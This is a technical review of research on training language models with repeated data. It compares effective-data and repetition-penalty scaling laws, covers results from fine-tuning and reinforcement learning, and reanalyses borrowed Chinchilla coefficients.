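Reasoning models often go through further training after fine-tuning, so a score taken before that training can mislead. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, followed fine-tuned models through reinforcement learning. In most of their experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Eight epochs gave a better score than two before reinforcement learning but a worse one after it. Held-out loss, which looked irrelevant in Kopiczko's results, helped predict which models would gain less from reinforcement learning.

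Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, found that training on a few repeated solutions, rather than many distinct ones, made a model's performance more vulnerable to later fine-tuning. Sheikh trained Qwen3.5-9B either on 579 of its own correct solutions, about eight times each, or on 4,480 solutions once each. Both versions then solved about 95 percent of held-out competition problems. After one epoch of unrelated instruction tuning, the version trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0 percent, while the other stayed at 94.8. A harsher stage, at three times the learning rate, reduced the repeated-solution version to 59.3 percent.

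Sheikh also trained a version on the same 579 problems, repeated just as often but with a new correct solution each time. This version lost no accuracy, so the harm came from repeating the same text rather than from having few problems. Five updates on new reasoning examples restored nearly all of the accuracy lost to repetition.

### Reusing problems in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works much like Sheikh's harmless version. The dataset contains problems and final answers but no worked solutions. At each step, the model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks their final answers. The update then makes attempts that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. When a problem repeats, the model writes new attempts, so it trains on new text. The reward stops providing a training signal for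 a problem only when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested repetition on Qwen2.5 models by fixing the total number of problems processed and varying how often each one recurred. The models' error rate on held-out problems did not change significantly up to 25 uses of each problem, but at 100 uses the models showed clear signs of overfitting.

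In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score. The model made 1,024 attempts at the single problem per step and overfitted only after more than a million attempts. By then its attempts at the training problem were mixed with multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test problems stayed normal.

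Test scores kept rising long after the model had mastered the training problem, which is surprising if a model learns nothing when all its answers earn the same reward. An extra term in the loss that rewards varied output partly explains this. Without it, Wang and colleagues saw little improvement beyond step 150. The term may also help explain why their model tolerated far more data reuse than Tan's, but the two setups differ in too many ways to be sure.

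### New abilities or old ones

Wang's comparison was fair to the large dataset, since test scores from training on it had levelled off by about step 1,000 of 2,000. It is less clear what the model learned from the single problem. The base model could already solve nearly all of it, and the answer used for grading, 12.8, was slightly off (12.7 is closer). When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and kept only the term that encourages varied output, the MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points, about 70 percent of the full gain. They attribute part of the improvement to correcting the format of the answers, and say the same of training on the full dataset.

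Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the one that trained on a single example, and found that most had understated how well the models did before training. An understated starting score makes the gain from training on one problem look larger than it is. It doesn't affect the finding that training on one problem scored the same as training on 1,209, because both runs began from the same model.

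*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines when such results occur. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score from 40.8 to 57.5 percent but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 32.5 to 26.8 percent. Qwen may have been trained on the test problems, since it could complete 21 percent of them word for word from the first 60 percent of their text. Wu and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because random rewards also helped on uncontaminated tasks that the models were already good at. Training on one example likewise worked mainly where the model was already strong. On unfamiliar logic puzzles, ordinary reinforcement learning with many problems and correct rewards raised Qwen's score from 1.5 to 42.6 percent.

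Reinforcement learning can therefore do more than bring out abilities the model already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it builds new chains of reasoning out of steps the model can already do, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also reports that the range of problems a model can solve expanded. But neither paper shows that a handful of problems is enough to produce new abilities. Sheikh's evidence on supervised fine-tuning suggests that it is not. On an artificial skill that the base model could not perform within its token limit, the main harm from repetition was that the model learned less. The large gains from very few examples are best read as bringing out abilities the model had already gained in pretraining.

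### Counting the compute

In fine-tuning for reasoning, the number of distinct examples is a poor indicator of how much compute a run used or how much the model improved. Kopiczko's runs on 400 and 51,200 examples took the same amount of training. At that budget, Qwen3-4B scored 8.4 percent with 51,200 examples, 29.1 percent with 6,400, and 12.4 percent with 400.

Generating more distinct examples takes more compute. The teacher model uses about two operations per parameter to write a token, and the student uses about six per parameter to train on it. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student, that is about 16 billion operations to write a token and 42 billion to train on it. Training on each solution 16 times spreads the writing compute over those uses and cuts total compute by about a quarter, a saving that doesn't appear when only training compute is counted.

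In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text, so each token requires at least eight operations per parameter regardless of the number of problems. To choose their single problem, Wang and colleagues also first trained on all 1,209 for 500 steps, though many other problems worked nearly as well. Trained on the chosen problem, the model peaked at 74.0 percent on MATH500 at step 1,860. With the full set and the same number of attempts per step, it reached 75.2 percent at step 1,160. Reducing the dataset to one problem therefore saved no compute, since the run needed 60 percent more steps to reach a slightly lower peak.

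## The four-epoch result for repeated text

Fine-tuning on repeated solutions mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, so those results are little help in estimating how much a model learns from ordinary text the second or fourth time it is trained on it. For that, most forecasts are based on work by Muennighoff and colleagues, published in 2023 and extended in a 2025 journal version. Their best-known finding is that training for four epochs on the same text is nearly as good as training for one epoch on four times as much text. They also fitted a formula that converts any number of epochs into an equivalent amount of fresh text. The formula has a single constant for repetition, so a forecast for a much larger corpus depends on whether that constant stays the same.

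### The experiments

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. The longest runs processed 900 billion tokens, counting repeats, and some models trained on their data for up to 1,500 epochs. The text came from C4, a filtered crawl of English web pages. Every run repeated its whole corpus and reshuffled it after each epoch. The smaller corpora were subsets of the larger ones, so they differed in size but not in the kind of text. Training continued to its planned end even if the held-out loss started to rise.

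To measure how much repeating data hurts performance, the team held compute fixed and varied the amount of unique data. They trained models of 2.8, 4.2 and 8.7 billion parameters on 55, 84 and 178 billion tokens, which are close to the compute-optimal amounts for a single pass. For each model size, they used eight corpora of different sizes and repeated the smallest corpus for 44 epochs to fill the run.

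They trained 164 models to find out how a developer with limited text should use extra compute. They fixed the unique data at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied both model size and the number of epochs.

### Four epochs at equal compute

The 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 44 billion tokens four times ended with a held-out loss 0.5 percent higher than the one trained on 178 billion tokens once. Muennighoff and colleagues call differences of this size negligible, but on the Chinchilla curve they fitted for C4, a 0.5 percent rise in loss at this scale is equivalent to losing roughly 15 percent of the compute.

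The team also tested the models on 19 language tasks, scaling the scores so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. The average scores were:

| Epochs | 2.8 billion parameters | 4.2 billion parameters | 8.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| 7 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 23.5 |
| 14 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
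| 44 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 18.3 |

Up to four epochs, the differences in score are within the noise. The scores for the two smaller sizes are averages over five runs, with standard errors of 0.2 to 1.7 points. The largest size had one run per setting, and its score at three epochs was 24.3, lower than at four. By 14 epochs all three sizes scored lower, and by 44 they scored much lower.

A few repeats also made little difference on OSCAR, a noisier web corpus than C4. Removing duplicated passages from a corpus of 100 million tokens raised the loss somewhat but left the best number of epochs at 59, so hidden duplicates in C4 do not explain the result.

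The benefit of repeating data fell quickly after the first few epochs. For a 4.2-billion-parameter model trained on 12 billion unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that additional compute stops helping at about 40 epochs.

### The effective-data formula

To predict the loss at any number of epochs, the team replaced D in the Chinchilla law with effective data, D′. The 2023 version derives it in four steps:

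1. Suppose that the first pass over U tokens is worth U fresh tokens, and that every later pass is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before it.
2. After R repetitions, the total is U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U. This geometric series sums to U + U × ((1 − δ)/δ) × (1 − (1 − δ)^R).
3. Define R* = (1 − δ)/δ. When δ is small, R* is close to 1/δ, and (1 − δ)^R is close to e^(−R/R*).
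4. Substituting both gives

D′ = U(1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))).

The fitted value of R* is 15.39, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.06, so each pass is worth about 6 percent less than the previous one.

For small R, the exponential is approximately 1 − R/R* + R²/(2R*²), and the formula becomes

D′ ≈ U(1 + R − R²/(2R*)).

When R is small, D′ is close to U(1 + R), the total number of tokens seen, so repeated text counts almost as much as new text. The shortfall grows roughly with the square of R at first, and at four epochs it is only about 0.3U out of 4U. For large R, the exponential term approaches zero and D′ approaches U(1 + R*), or 16.4U. Under the formula, no amount of repetition can do better than a single pass over 16.4 times as much text.

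With R* = 15.39, the formula gives these values:

| Epochs | Repetitions (R) | Effective data (D′) | Share of tokens seen | Value of the last epoch, compared with a fresh one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.97U | 98% | 97% |
| 4 | 3 | 3.73U | 93% | 85% |
| 16 | 15 | 10.58U | 66% | 39% |
| 64 | 63 | 16.13U | 25% | 2% |

Going from 16 epochs to 64 quadruples compute but increases effective data by only about half. Muennighoff and colleagues describe R* as roughly the half-life of repeated data. More exactly, after R* repetitions, the repeated tokens are worth on average 63 percent as much as fresh ones. They conclude that repetition gives meaningful gains up to about 16 epochs.

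### Excess parameters and the advice to train smaller models

Effective data is only half of the fitted law. A very large model trained on very little text also wastes parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues give the extreme case of a single token, from which 9 billion extra parameters can learn nothing that the first billion have not. They therefore discounted parameters in the same way as data:

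N′ = U_N(1 + R_N*(1 − e^(−R_N/R_N*))).

U_N is the compute-optimal model size for one pass over the unique data, about one parameter for every 20 tokens. R_N is the model's excess size as a multiple of U_N, so a model four times as large as U_N has an R_N of 3. If the model is no larger than U_N, N′ equals N. The predicted loss is E + A/N′^α + B/D′^β.

The fitted R_N* is 5.31, so excess parameters lose value about three times as fast as repeated tokens. A developer who has run out of new text should therefore put most additional compute into more epochs, whereas the Chinchilla law would divide it equally between epochs and model size.

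The team tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and a budget of 9.3 × 10^21 FLOPs. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for 7.1 epochs, the Chinchilla split, reached a loss of 2.376. A 6.3-billion-parameter model trained for 9.7 epochs used the same compute and reached 2.359. Its average task score was also higher (25.9 compared with 23.5), but most of that gap comes from two small tests with 56 and 277 questions. The loss is better evidence, although it comes from only one run of each model.

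Muennighoff's team applied the same reasoning to Galactica, a language model trained mostly on scientific text. Its developers trained a 120-billion-parameter model for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion unique tokens, and stopped because the held-out loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth epoch. The team saw similar rises in their own runs that soon passed. By their scaling law, training a 40-billion-parameter model for 12.75 epochs would have been a better use of the compute. In 2026, Lovelace and colleagues gave the opposite advice, recommending larger models and fewer epochs.

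The full law fits the data only moderately well. It accounts for 78 percent of the variation in loss across the 182 runs it was fitted to, compared with 14 percent for the plain Chinchilla law. Muennighoff and colleagues left out most runs in which more epochs or parameters had made the loss worse, because their formula allows the loss to level off but never to rise. For the same reason, the formula underestimated the loss of the 44-epoch runs.

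The ceiling also comes more from the chosen curve than from the team's observations. For 100 million unique tokens, the law gives a lowest possible loss of 3.88 nats with unlimited epochs and parameters, but the best run reached a lower loss of 3.72. For 400 million and 1.5 billion unique tokens, the best runs reached 3.26 and 2.86, above the law's limits of 3.10 and 2.64.

### Two values of R*

The R* value of 15.4 applies only alongside the discount on parameters. When Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the same runs with a discount on data alone, R* fell to 2.9. That version fits nearly as well, accounting for 74 percent of the variation. It lowers the value of four epochs from 3.7U to 2.9U and the ceiling from 16.4U to 3.9U.

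The 8.7-billion-parameter model shows why the two values differ so much. With 44 billion unique tokens, the compute-optimal size for one pass is only 2.2 billion parameters, so the law treats the parameters beyond that as excess and gives the model an effective size of 7.2 billion. For the four-epoch run, the law predicts a loss about 0.7 percent higher than with fresh data, and the measured increase was 0.5 percent. Nearly three quarters of the predicted increase comes from the parameter term, so a forecast that uses R* = 15.4 but keeps the actual parameter count N leaves most of it out.

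A more recent measurement supports the lower value for comparisons at a fixed model size. Chai and Xiong found that, for training budgets of up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, at four to five epochs. They estimated the value of repeated tokens by comparison with single-epoch runs of the same model, which attributes the entire penalty to the data. Under the effective-data formula, this point would come at about 25 epochs if R* is 15.4 and at about 6 if it is 2.9. Some of the agreement with 2.9 may be coincidence, since Chai and Xiong used a different optimizer and no weight decay, which makes repetition more harmful.

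They agree with the earlier study about the first few passes. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one at every budget they tried. At the compute-optimal ratio, their fitted law also predicts that loss rises by only about 0.01 bits per byte of text after four epochs.

R* also depends on what the model is trained to predict. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) refitted the formula to masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words rather than always predict the next one. R* for these models was about 500. Different words are hidden in each epoch, so the model has new predictions to make from the same text. R* is thus a property of the whole training method, and Muennighoff and colleagues expected it to change with the learning rate, the optimizer and other settings they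 had kept fixed.

### The effective reuse rate

Even with one training method, R* may depend on the size of the corpus. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025; accepted at ICLR 2026) studies this using the effective reuse rate, E(K, U), where K is the number of epochs and U is the number of distinct examples. The paper uses N instead of U, but N already stands for parameters here.

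The reuse rate E(K, U) compares training for K epochs on U examples with training for a single pass over fresh data, each with its best learning rate. It is the size of the smallest dataset that gives an equally low test loss in one pass, divided by U. If E(4, U) = 4, four epochs are as good as one pass over four times the data. In Muennighoff's formula, the reuse rate is 1 + R*(1 − e^(−(K−1)/R*)), which does not depend on U.

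Yan and colleagues worked out the reuse rate for linear regression, where the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs and the labels contain random noise. Training adjusts the weights after each example, using a constant learning rate. The remaining error has three sources:

- Starting error is what remains of the initial, wrong weights. It shrinks with the total number of steps, K × U.
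- Jitter comes from adjusting the weights after single noisy examples, and it is proportional to the learning rate.
- Sampling error comes from the noise in the U available labels. It is about σ²d/(2U), where σ² is the variance of the noise, and extra epochs cannot remove it.

A longer run can use a lower learning rate. With the best learning rate, starting error and jitter together fall roughly as log(KU)/(KU), whether the examples are new or repeated. As long as K is much smaller than log U, these two errors make up most of the total, and the reuse rate is close to K. Once K is much larger than log U, most of the error is sampling error, which further epochs don't reduce. The reuse rate then levels off at a constant times log U, so the ceiling doubles when U grows from a million examples to a trillion.

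This proof assumes that the inputs vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction, and that K grows no faster than about U^0.1. Text is different because most words and facts are rare. Yan and colleagues therefore analyzed a second, noiseless model in which each example contains one feature. The feature of rank i appears with probability proportional to i^(−(a−b)), and each encounter with it removes a share of its error proportional to i^(−b), so the model learns rarer features more slowly.

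A dataset of U examples contains features up to a rank of about U^(1/(a−b)), and learning the rarest of them takes about U^(b/(a−b)) passes. The reuse rate levels off at about the same number of passes. For a = 4.5 and b = 1, the predicted exponent b/(a−b) is 2/7, or 0.286, and the exponent measured in a simulation was 0.279. With that exponent, a dataset a thousand times larger supports about seven times as many useful epochs, because it contains more rare features that a single pass leaves half-learned.

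The logarithmic result depends on the constant learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which removes much of the jitter. With that change, a single pass in the noisy regression problem comes within a constant factor of the best possible error, and the reuse rate can't exceed a bound set by how unevenly the inputs vary, however large the dataset is. How the reuse rate approaches that bound is an open question.

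### The test on language models

Yan and colleagues also trained a language model with 331 million parameters on 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 2 billion tokens of web text, for 100 epochs each. A run on 200 billion fresh tokens supplied the single-pass losses for comparison. They defined the saturation point as the number of epochs at which the reuse rate falls below 0.75K, so that the average token seen is worth less than three quarters of a fresh one. With U in billions of tokens, the saturation points followed

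K ≈ 0.80 log U + 5.21.

If the logarithm is natural, as in the theorems, this is about four epochs for the smallest corpus and six for the largest. Repeated data was almost as useful as new data for the first few epochs, which agrees with Muennighoff's four-epoch finding.

The team repeated the test with a learning rate that decays in a final epoch, because the constant rate was the weak point of the theory. The trend held and was steeper, at 2.35 log U + 5.25. This second line is less certain because it covers only four corpus sizes, and for each size the team extrapolated from a three-coefficient curve fitted to four runs.

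Muennighoff's formula with R* = 15.4 places the same threshold at about 11 epochs for every corpus. The corpora in this test therefore saturated earlier than the formula predicts. Yan's fitted lines reach 11 epochs only for larger corpora, at about 14 billion unique tokens with a decaying learning rate and more than 2 trillion with a constant one.

### Extrapolating to larger corpora

Most of the heavily repeated runs used to fit R* had small corpora, since the three grids with fixed data had at most 1.5 billion unique tokens. If larger datasets can be repeated more, R* may understate the value of repeating a modern corpus. The proofs don't show by how much, because they cover linear models, whose features are fixed in advance, while a neural network also learns its features. The language-model trend is more relevant, but it covers only a tenfold range of dataset sizes. Yan and colleagues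 note that Qwen3's training data had 36 trillion tokens, 18,000 times as many as their largest repeated corpus. Extended to that size, their two lines give saturation points of about 14 and 30 epochs.

Another explanation for the trend is that larger corpora also meant more text per parameter, because the language model stayed the same size throughout. Chai and Xiong varied corpus size and text per parameter separately, using models of 23 to 361 million parameters. Repeated tokens became worth half as much as fresh ones at four or five epochs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at 10 to 12 epochs with 300. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, that point hardly changed with model size, even though the larger models had proportionally larger corpora.

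On this evidence, developers can expect some extra useful epochs if they train a fairly small model on a lot of text, which also gives them a model that takes less compute to run after training. They should not count on extra useful epochs if they enlarge the model and the corpus together.

The choice of R* matters most for forecasts that assume heavy repetition. With 10 trillion unique tokens, four epochs count as 37 trillion fresh tokens if R* is 15.4, and as 29 trillion if it is 2.9. At 16 epochs, the figures are 106 trillion and 39 trillion.

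## When more epochs raise the loss

Extra epochs can raise the loss in real runs. The effective-data formula doesn't allow for this, because at any value of R* the worst extra epochs can do is stop helping. Of the 80 repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, 21 ended with a higher loss. Most of the 21 were 16-epoch runs with at most 20 training tokens per parameter.

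Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately left such rises out of their formula. They argued that a developer can easily avoid the harm by stopping earlier or using a smaller model, and they expected better regularization to prevent it. They also tried a version in which the exponents α and β shrink with repetition, so that the predicted loss can rise. It overestimated the benefit of repeating data, and they dropped it.

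In May 2026, Lovelace and colleagues proposed a scaling law that counts repeated tokens in full and adds a separate penalty for the harm caused by repetition. This changes the forecasts for heavily repeated runs and reverses the earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and epochs.

### From a discount to a penalty

Lovelace and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens from FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, for up to 16 epochs. All runs used the same learning rate and batch size and continued to their planned end. The team recorded the final held-out loss even if an earlier checkpoint had a lower one. The runs that repeated data cover a narrower range, from 25 to 500 million parameters and from 50 to 800 million unique tokens.

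To isolate the effect of repetition, the team fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs, used it to predict the loss of each run with repeated data as if all its tokens were new, and subtracted the prediction from the measured loss. For a given model and corpus, the difference grew as a power of R with an exponent above 1, so each additional epoch increased it by more than the one before. It also grew faster for larger models and smaller corpora.

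The simplest formula with these properties has one new constant, P:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U.

D still includes every repeated token. The penalty is proportional to the number of repetitions and to the number of parameters per unique token. A more flexible version has four constants:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ.

With a single epoch, R is zero and both versions reduce to the Chinchilla law. For standard weight decay, the fitted exponents are δ = 1.675, κ = 1.345 and γ = 0.6355. With these values, doubling the repetitions multiplies the penalty by 3.2, and doubling the model size multiplies it by 2.5. Doubling the unique data at the same number of epochs divides the penalty by 1.8.

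The table shows the share of variation in loss (R²) that each form explains among the repeated runs. The team refitted the constants for each set of runs. FineWeb-Edu is a more heavily filtered version of FineWeb.

| Repetition term | Constants | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Muennighoff's C4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount on data | 1 | 58% | 63% | 84% |
| Discount on data and parameters | 2 | 58% | 63% | 87% |
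| Simple penalty | 1 | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Flexible penalty | 4 | 99% | 99% | 96% |

A formula with four constants should fit better than a formula with one, so the fairest comparison is between the two forms with a single constant. In that comparison, the penalty fits better on all three sets of runs, including those Muennighoff's team used to develop the discount. But the size of the advantage depends on the training settings. With ten times stronger weight decay, which reduces overfitting, the discount on data explained 95 percent of the variation in the FineWeb runs.

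A penalty of this kind also fitted Chai and Xiong's 175 runs, with a typical error of 3 percent, compared with 13 percent for an effective-data law. An effective-data law can't predict a loss above that of a single pass over the unique tokens, so no choice of constants would let it match their 21 worst runs. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a particle physics paper, also adds a repetition penalty to its scaling law. Its models learn from jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. A model with 31.5 million parameters did best with 5 passes when it had 10 million jets and with 17 passes when it had a billion.

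### A worked example

Take a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, a combination within the range of the repeated runs. In Lovelace's fit for standard weight decay, the floor E is 1.838 nats, and the model-size term is

216.58/(2.5 × 10^8)^0.2999 = 0.656.

Together they contribute 2.495 nats to every run with this model. The data term is 4964.42/D^0.4274. For the penalty, P is 3.271 × 10^(−7), and

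3.271 × 10^(−7) × (N/U^0.6355)^1.345 = 0.00518,

so the penalty is 0.00518 × R^1.675. The last column of the table gives the loss from the effective-data form fitted to the same runs, for which R* is 7.75.

| Epochs | Tokens seen | Data term | Penalty | Predicted loss | Fresh tokens with the same loss | Loss in the effective-data form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 billion | 1.406 | 0 | 3.90 | 0.20 billion | 3.90 |
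| 4 | 0.8 billion | 0.777 | 0.033 | 3.30 | 0.73 billion | 3.32 |
| 8 | 1.6 billion | 0.578 | 0.135 | 3.21 | 0.98 billion | 3.17 |
| 12 | 2.4 billion | 0.486 | 0.288 | 3.27 | 0.81 billion | 3.11 |
| 16 | 3.2 billion | 0.430 | 0.484 | 3.41 | 0.55 billion | 3.08 |

Going from four epochs to eight lowers the data term by 0.20 nats and raises the penalty by 0.10, so the loss falls. Going from eight to twelve lowers the data term by only 0.09 and raises the penalty by 0.15, so the loss rises. The loss is lowest at about eight epochs, where 1.6 billion tokens of training are equivalent to about 1 billion fresh ones. Sixteen epochs take four times the compute of four epochs and give a worse model, but the effective-data form predicts that the loss keeps falling.

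Lovelace's team refitted the law to 250 random resamples of their runs and estimated the penalty at eight epochs to within about 0.014 nats. This corresponds to an uncertainty of about 5 percent in the equivalent number of fresh tokens.

Larger models reach the turning point sooner. With 500 million parameters and the same 200 million tokens, the law's minimum moves from about 8 epochs to 5. Chai and Xiong measured this shift directly by training models of different sizes on the same billion tokens. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When they enlarged the corpus in proportion to the model, the best number stayed close to 4.

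The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. In that second experiment, which used 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, twelve epochs of web text still gave a lower loss than one epoch at every model size. On computer code, twelve epochs gave a higher loss than one at every size, and the loss was lowest at about three. Chai and Xiong connect this difference with the text's predictability, since the more predictable of their seven sources degraded faster under repetition.

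### Larger models for fewer epochs

With a fixed corpus, a developer can spend additional compute on parameters or on epochs. Both raise the penalty, but epochs raise it faster, and with only one epoch there is no penalty, however large the model is. Once the compute budget is large enough, training a larger model for fewer epochs gives a lower loss. Under the Chinchilla law, by contrast, the best number of epochs keeps rising with compute, and under the effective-data law it rises more slowly but never falls.

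Lovelace and colleagues tested the three laws by training the model that each law ranked best for a given corpus and budget. They report perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Chinchilla law | Effective-data law | Penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 280 million parameters, 12 epochs: 25.31 | 500 million, 7 epochs: 23.91 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 22.90 |
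| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 390 million, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 550 million, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | 700 million, 10 epochs: 20.44 | 950 million, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

The penalty law gave the best model each time. With the other two laws, doubling the compute on 500 million tokens made the result worse.

The last row shows the effect of using a larger model and fewer epochs. For 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, the fitted law gives a model-size term of 0.48 nats, a data term of 0.36 and a penalty of 0.37. For 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, the terms are 0.34, 0.59 and 0.14. The larger model is trained on fewer tokens, which raises its predicted loss by 0.24 nats, but its size lowers the loss by 0.14 and the smaller penalty lowers it by 0.23. The predicted advantage is 0.13 nats, and the measured perplexities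 correspond to 0.14. This is a demanding test because the repeated runs used in the fit had at most 500 million parameters.

Lovelace's team also report better average scores for their models on 19 language tasks, but this evidence is weaker. When they trained the 700-million-parameter model for the middle row a second time, its perplexity hardly changed (from 18.48 to 18.52), but its average task score went from 1.30 to 1.36 bits per byte. That difference is as large as the model's advantage over the rival models.

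Exchanging epochs for parameters eventually stops helping. On 250 million tokens, the penalty law's best number of epochs falls from six at 3 × 10^18 FLOPs to five at 5 × 10^18 and two at 10^19, while the model grows from 350 million to 3 billion parameters. Lovelace and colleagues trained these three models and got perplexities of 23.38, 22.91 and 23.13, so the last doubling of compute made the model slightly worse. On 500 million tokens, a model with 5 billion parameters trained for two epochs reached a perplexity of 18.16 at 3 × 10^19 FLOPs, compared with 17.73 for the smaller budget in the table.

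Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, traced this reversal to the law itself. For 100 million unique tokens, the law's predicted loss reaches a minimum at around 10^18 FLOPs and then rises, even with the best split between model size and epochs at every compute budget. At very large budgets, the best split is a single epoch with an ever larger model. But with the fitted coefficients, the law predicts that one epoch on 100 million tokens cannot bring the loss below 3.73 nats at any model size, while a model with 150 million parameters reaches about 3.50 nats in nine or ten epochs.

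When more epochs raise the loss, a developer does better to leave the extra compute unused or change the training method. Baron and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to settings such as weight decay, which Lovelace's team held fixed within each sweep. Larger models and longer runs need stronger regularization, so part of the measured penalty comes from poor tuning.

Chai and Xiong give different advice for smaller budgets. Under their fitted law, it is best to increase model size and epochs together, each roughly as the square root of compute, until the loss stops improving. For 500 million unique tokens, it stops at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Lovelace's runs on a corpus of the same size kept improving up to 2.2 billion parameters, but that model was trained on only about 0.7 tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong fitted their law to runs without weight decay and with at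 least 5 tokens per parameter, and they say that larger models below that ratio could bring further gains.

*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) finds theoretically that the advice changes at a similar point. In its analysis, the single-pass rules work until the best model size for one-pass training becomes comparable to the dataset size. Beyond that, overfitting can change the best use of compute.

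### Why the earlier study favored smaller models

Lovelace and colleagues reanalyzed the runs behind Muennighoff's advice to put most additional compute into epochs and concluded that the advice came from borrowed coefficients.

Muennighoff's team needed a single-pass law for C4, their training corpus. Hoffmann's team had trained models on C4 but had not published coefficients for it. So Muennighoff's team took 54 data points from those earlier runs, assumed that α and β were equal, and fitted

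L = 1.87 + 521/N^0.353 + 1488/D^0.353.

Muennighoff's team checked this law by computing its best split of compute between parameters and data at a budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs. The result was 70 billion parameters, close to the 73 billion that Hoffmann's team had estimated for C4. But the best split does not depend on the floor E, and it stays the same if A and B are both too small by the same factor, so a law can pass this check and still predict the wrong losses. Muennighoff's team then kept the law's coefficients fixed and fitted only the two repetition constants, R* for data and R_N* for parameters, to their own runs.

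The borrowed law explained only 71 percent of the variation in loss across the 29 single-epoch runs in the collection, while the law that Lovelace and colleagues refitted to those runs explained 99 percent. A refit that kept α and β equal did just as well, so that assumption did not cause the borrowed law's poor fit.

Both groups had trained on C4, but with different tokenizers, preprocessing and training code. The tokenizer alone can shift the loss, because a larger vocabulary splits text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion fresh tokens, the borrowed law predicts a loss of 2.56 nats, while the coefficients that Lovelace's team fitted to Muennighoff's single-epoch runs give 2.87.

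With the base law fixed, only the two discounts could raise the predictions to match the measured losses. In a single-epoch run, the discount on data has no effect, but the discount on parameters does if the model is larger than the compute-optimal size for its data, so it compensated for much of the error. As a result, extra parameters appeared to lose their value quickly, and the fitted R_N* was 5.31.

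With the refitted base law, R_N* rises to 3,294, so excess parameters keep practically all their value and the parameter discount drops out of the formula. The two discounts together now explain an additional 7 percent of the variation in loss across the 182 runs, down from an apparent 35 percent. The recommended allocation for 25 billion unique tokens also reverses, to a larger model and fewer epochs than the Chinchilla split, as under the penalty law. When Lovelace's team fitted the same two discounts to their own FineWeb runs, the parameter discount also disappeared.

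In Muennighoff's direct test of the advice, a model with 6.3 billion parameters beat the 8.7-billion-parameter model given by the Chinchilla split, but that split came from the borrowed law. With Lovelace's coefficients for the same collection of runs, the Chinchilla split at the same budget gives a model of about 5.5 billion parameters. The winning model is larger than that, so its success doesn't show that repetition favors small models. The suggestion that Galactica should have been smaller rests on the same borrowed law.

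### Borrowing published coefficients

Anyone who adds a repetition term to a published scaling law should first check that the law predicts the losses of their own single-epoch runs. Here, 29 small runs were enough to reveal the error. Checking the best split is not enough. Nor is a large improvement in fit from the new term, since the term may be correcting the base law instead of measuring repetition. The constants 15.4 and 5.31 were fitted on top of the borrowed law and have no clear meaning with any other.

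The same caution applies to the penalty law. In its one-constant version, P is 0.023 on FineWeb and 0.022 on FineWeb-Edu with the same training settings, so changing the corpus made little difference. On Muennighoff's runs, P is 0.0029, about an eighth as large. Those runs differed in architecture and tokenizer as well as corpus, and nobody has established which difference is responsible.

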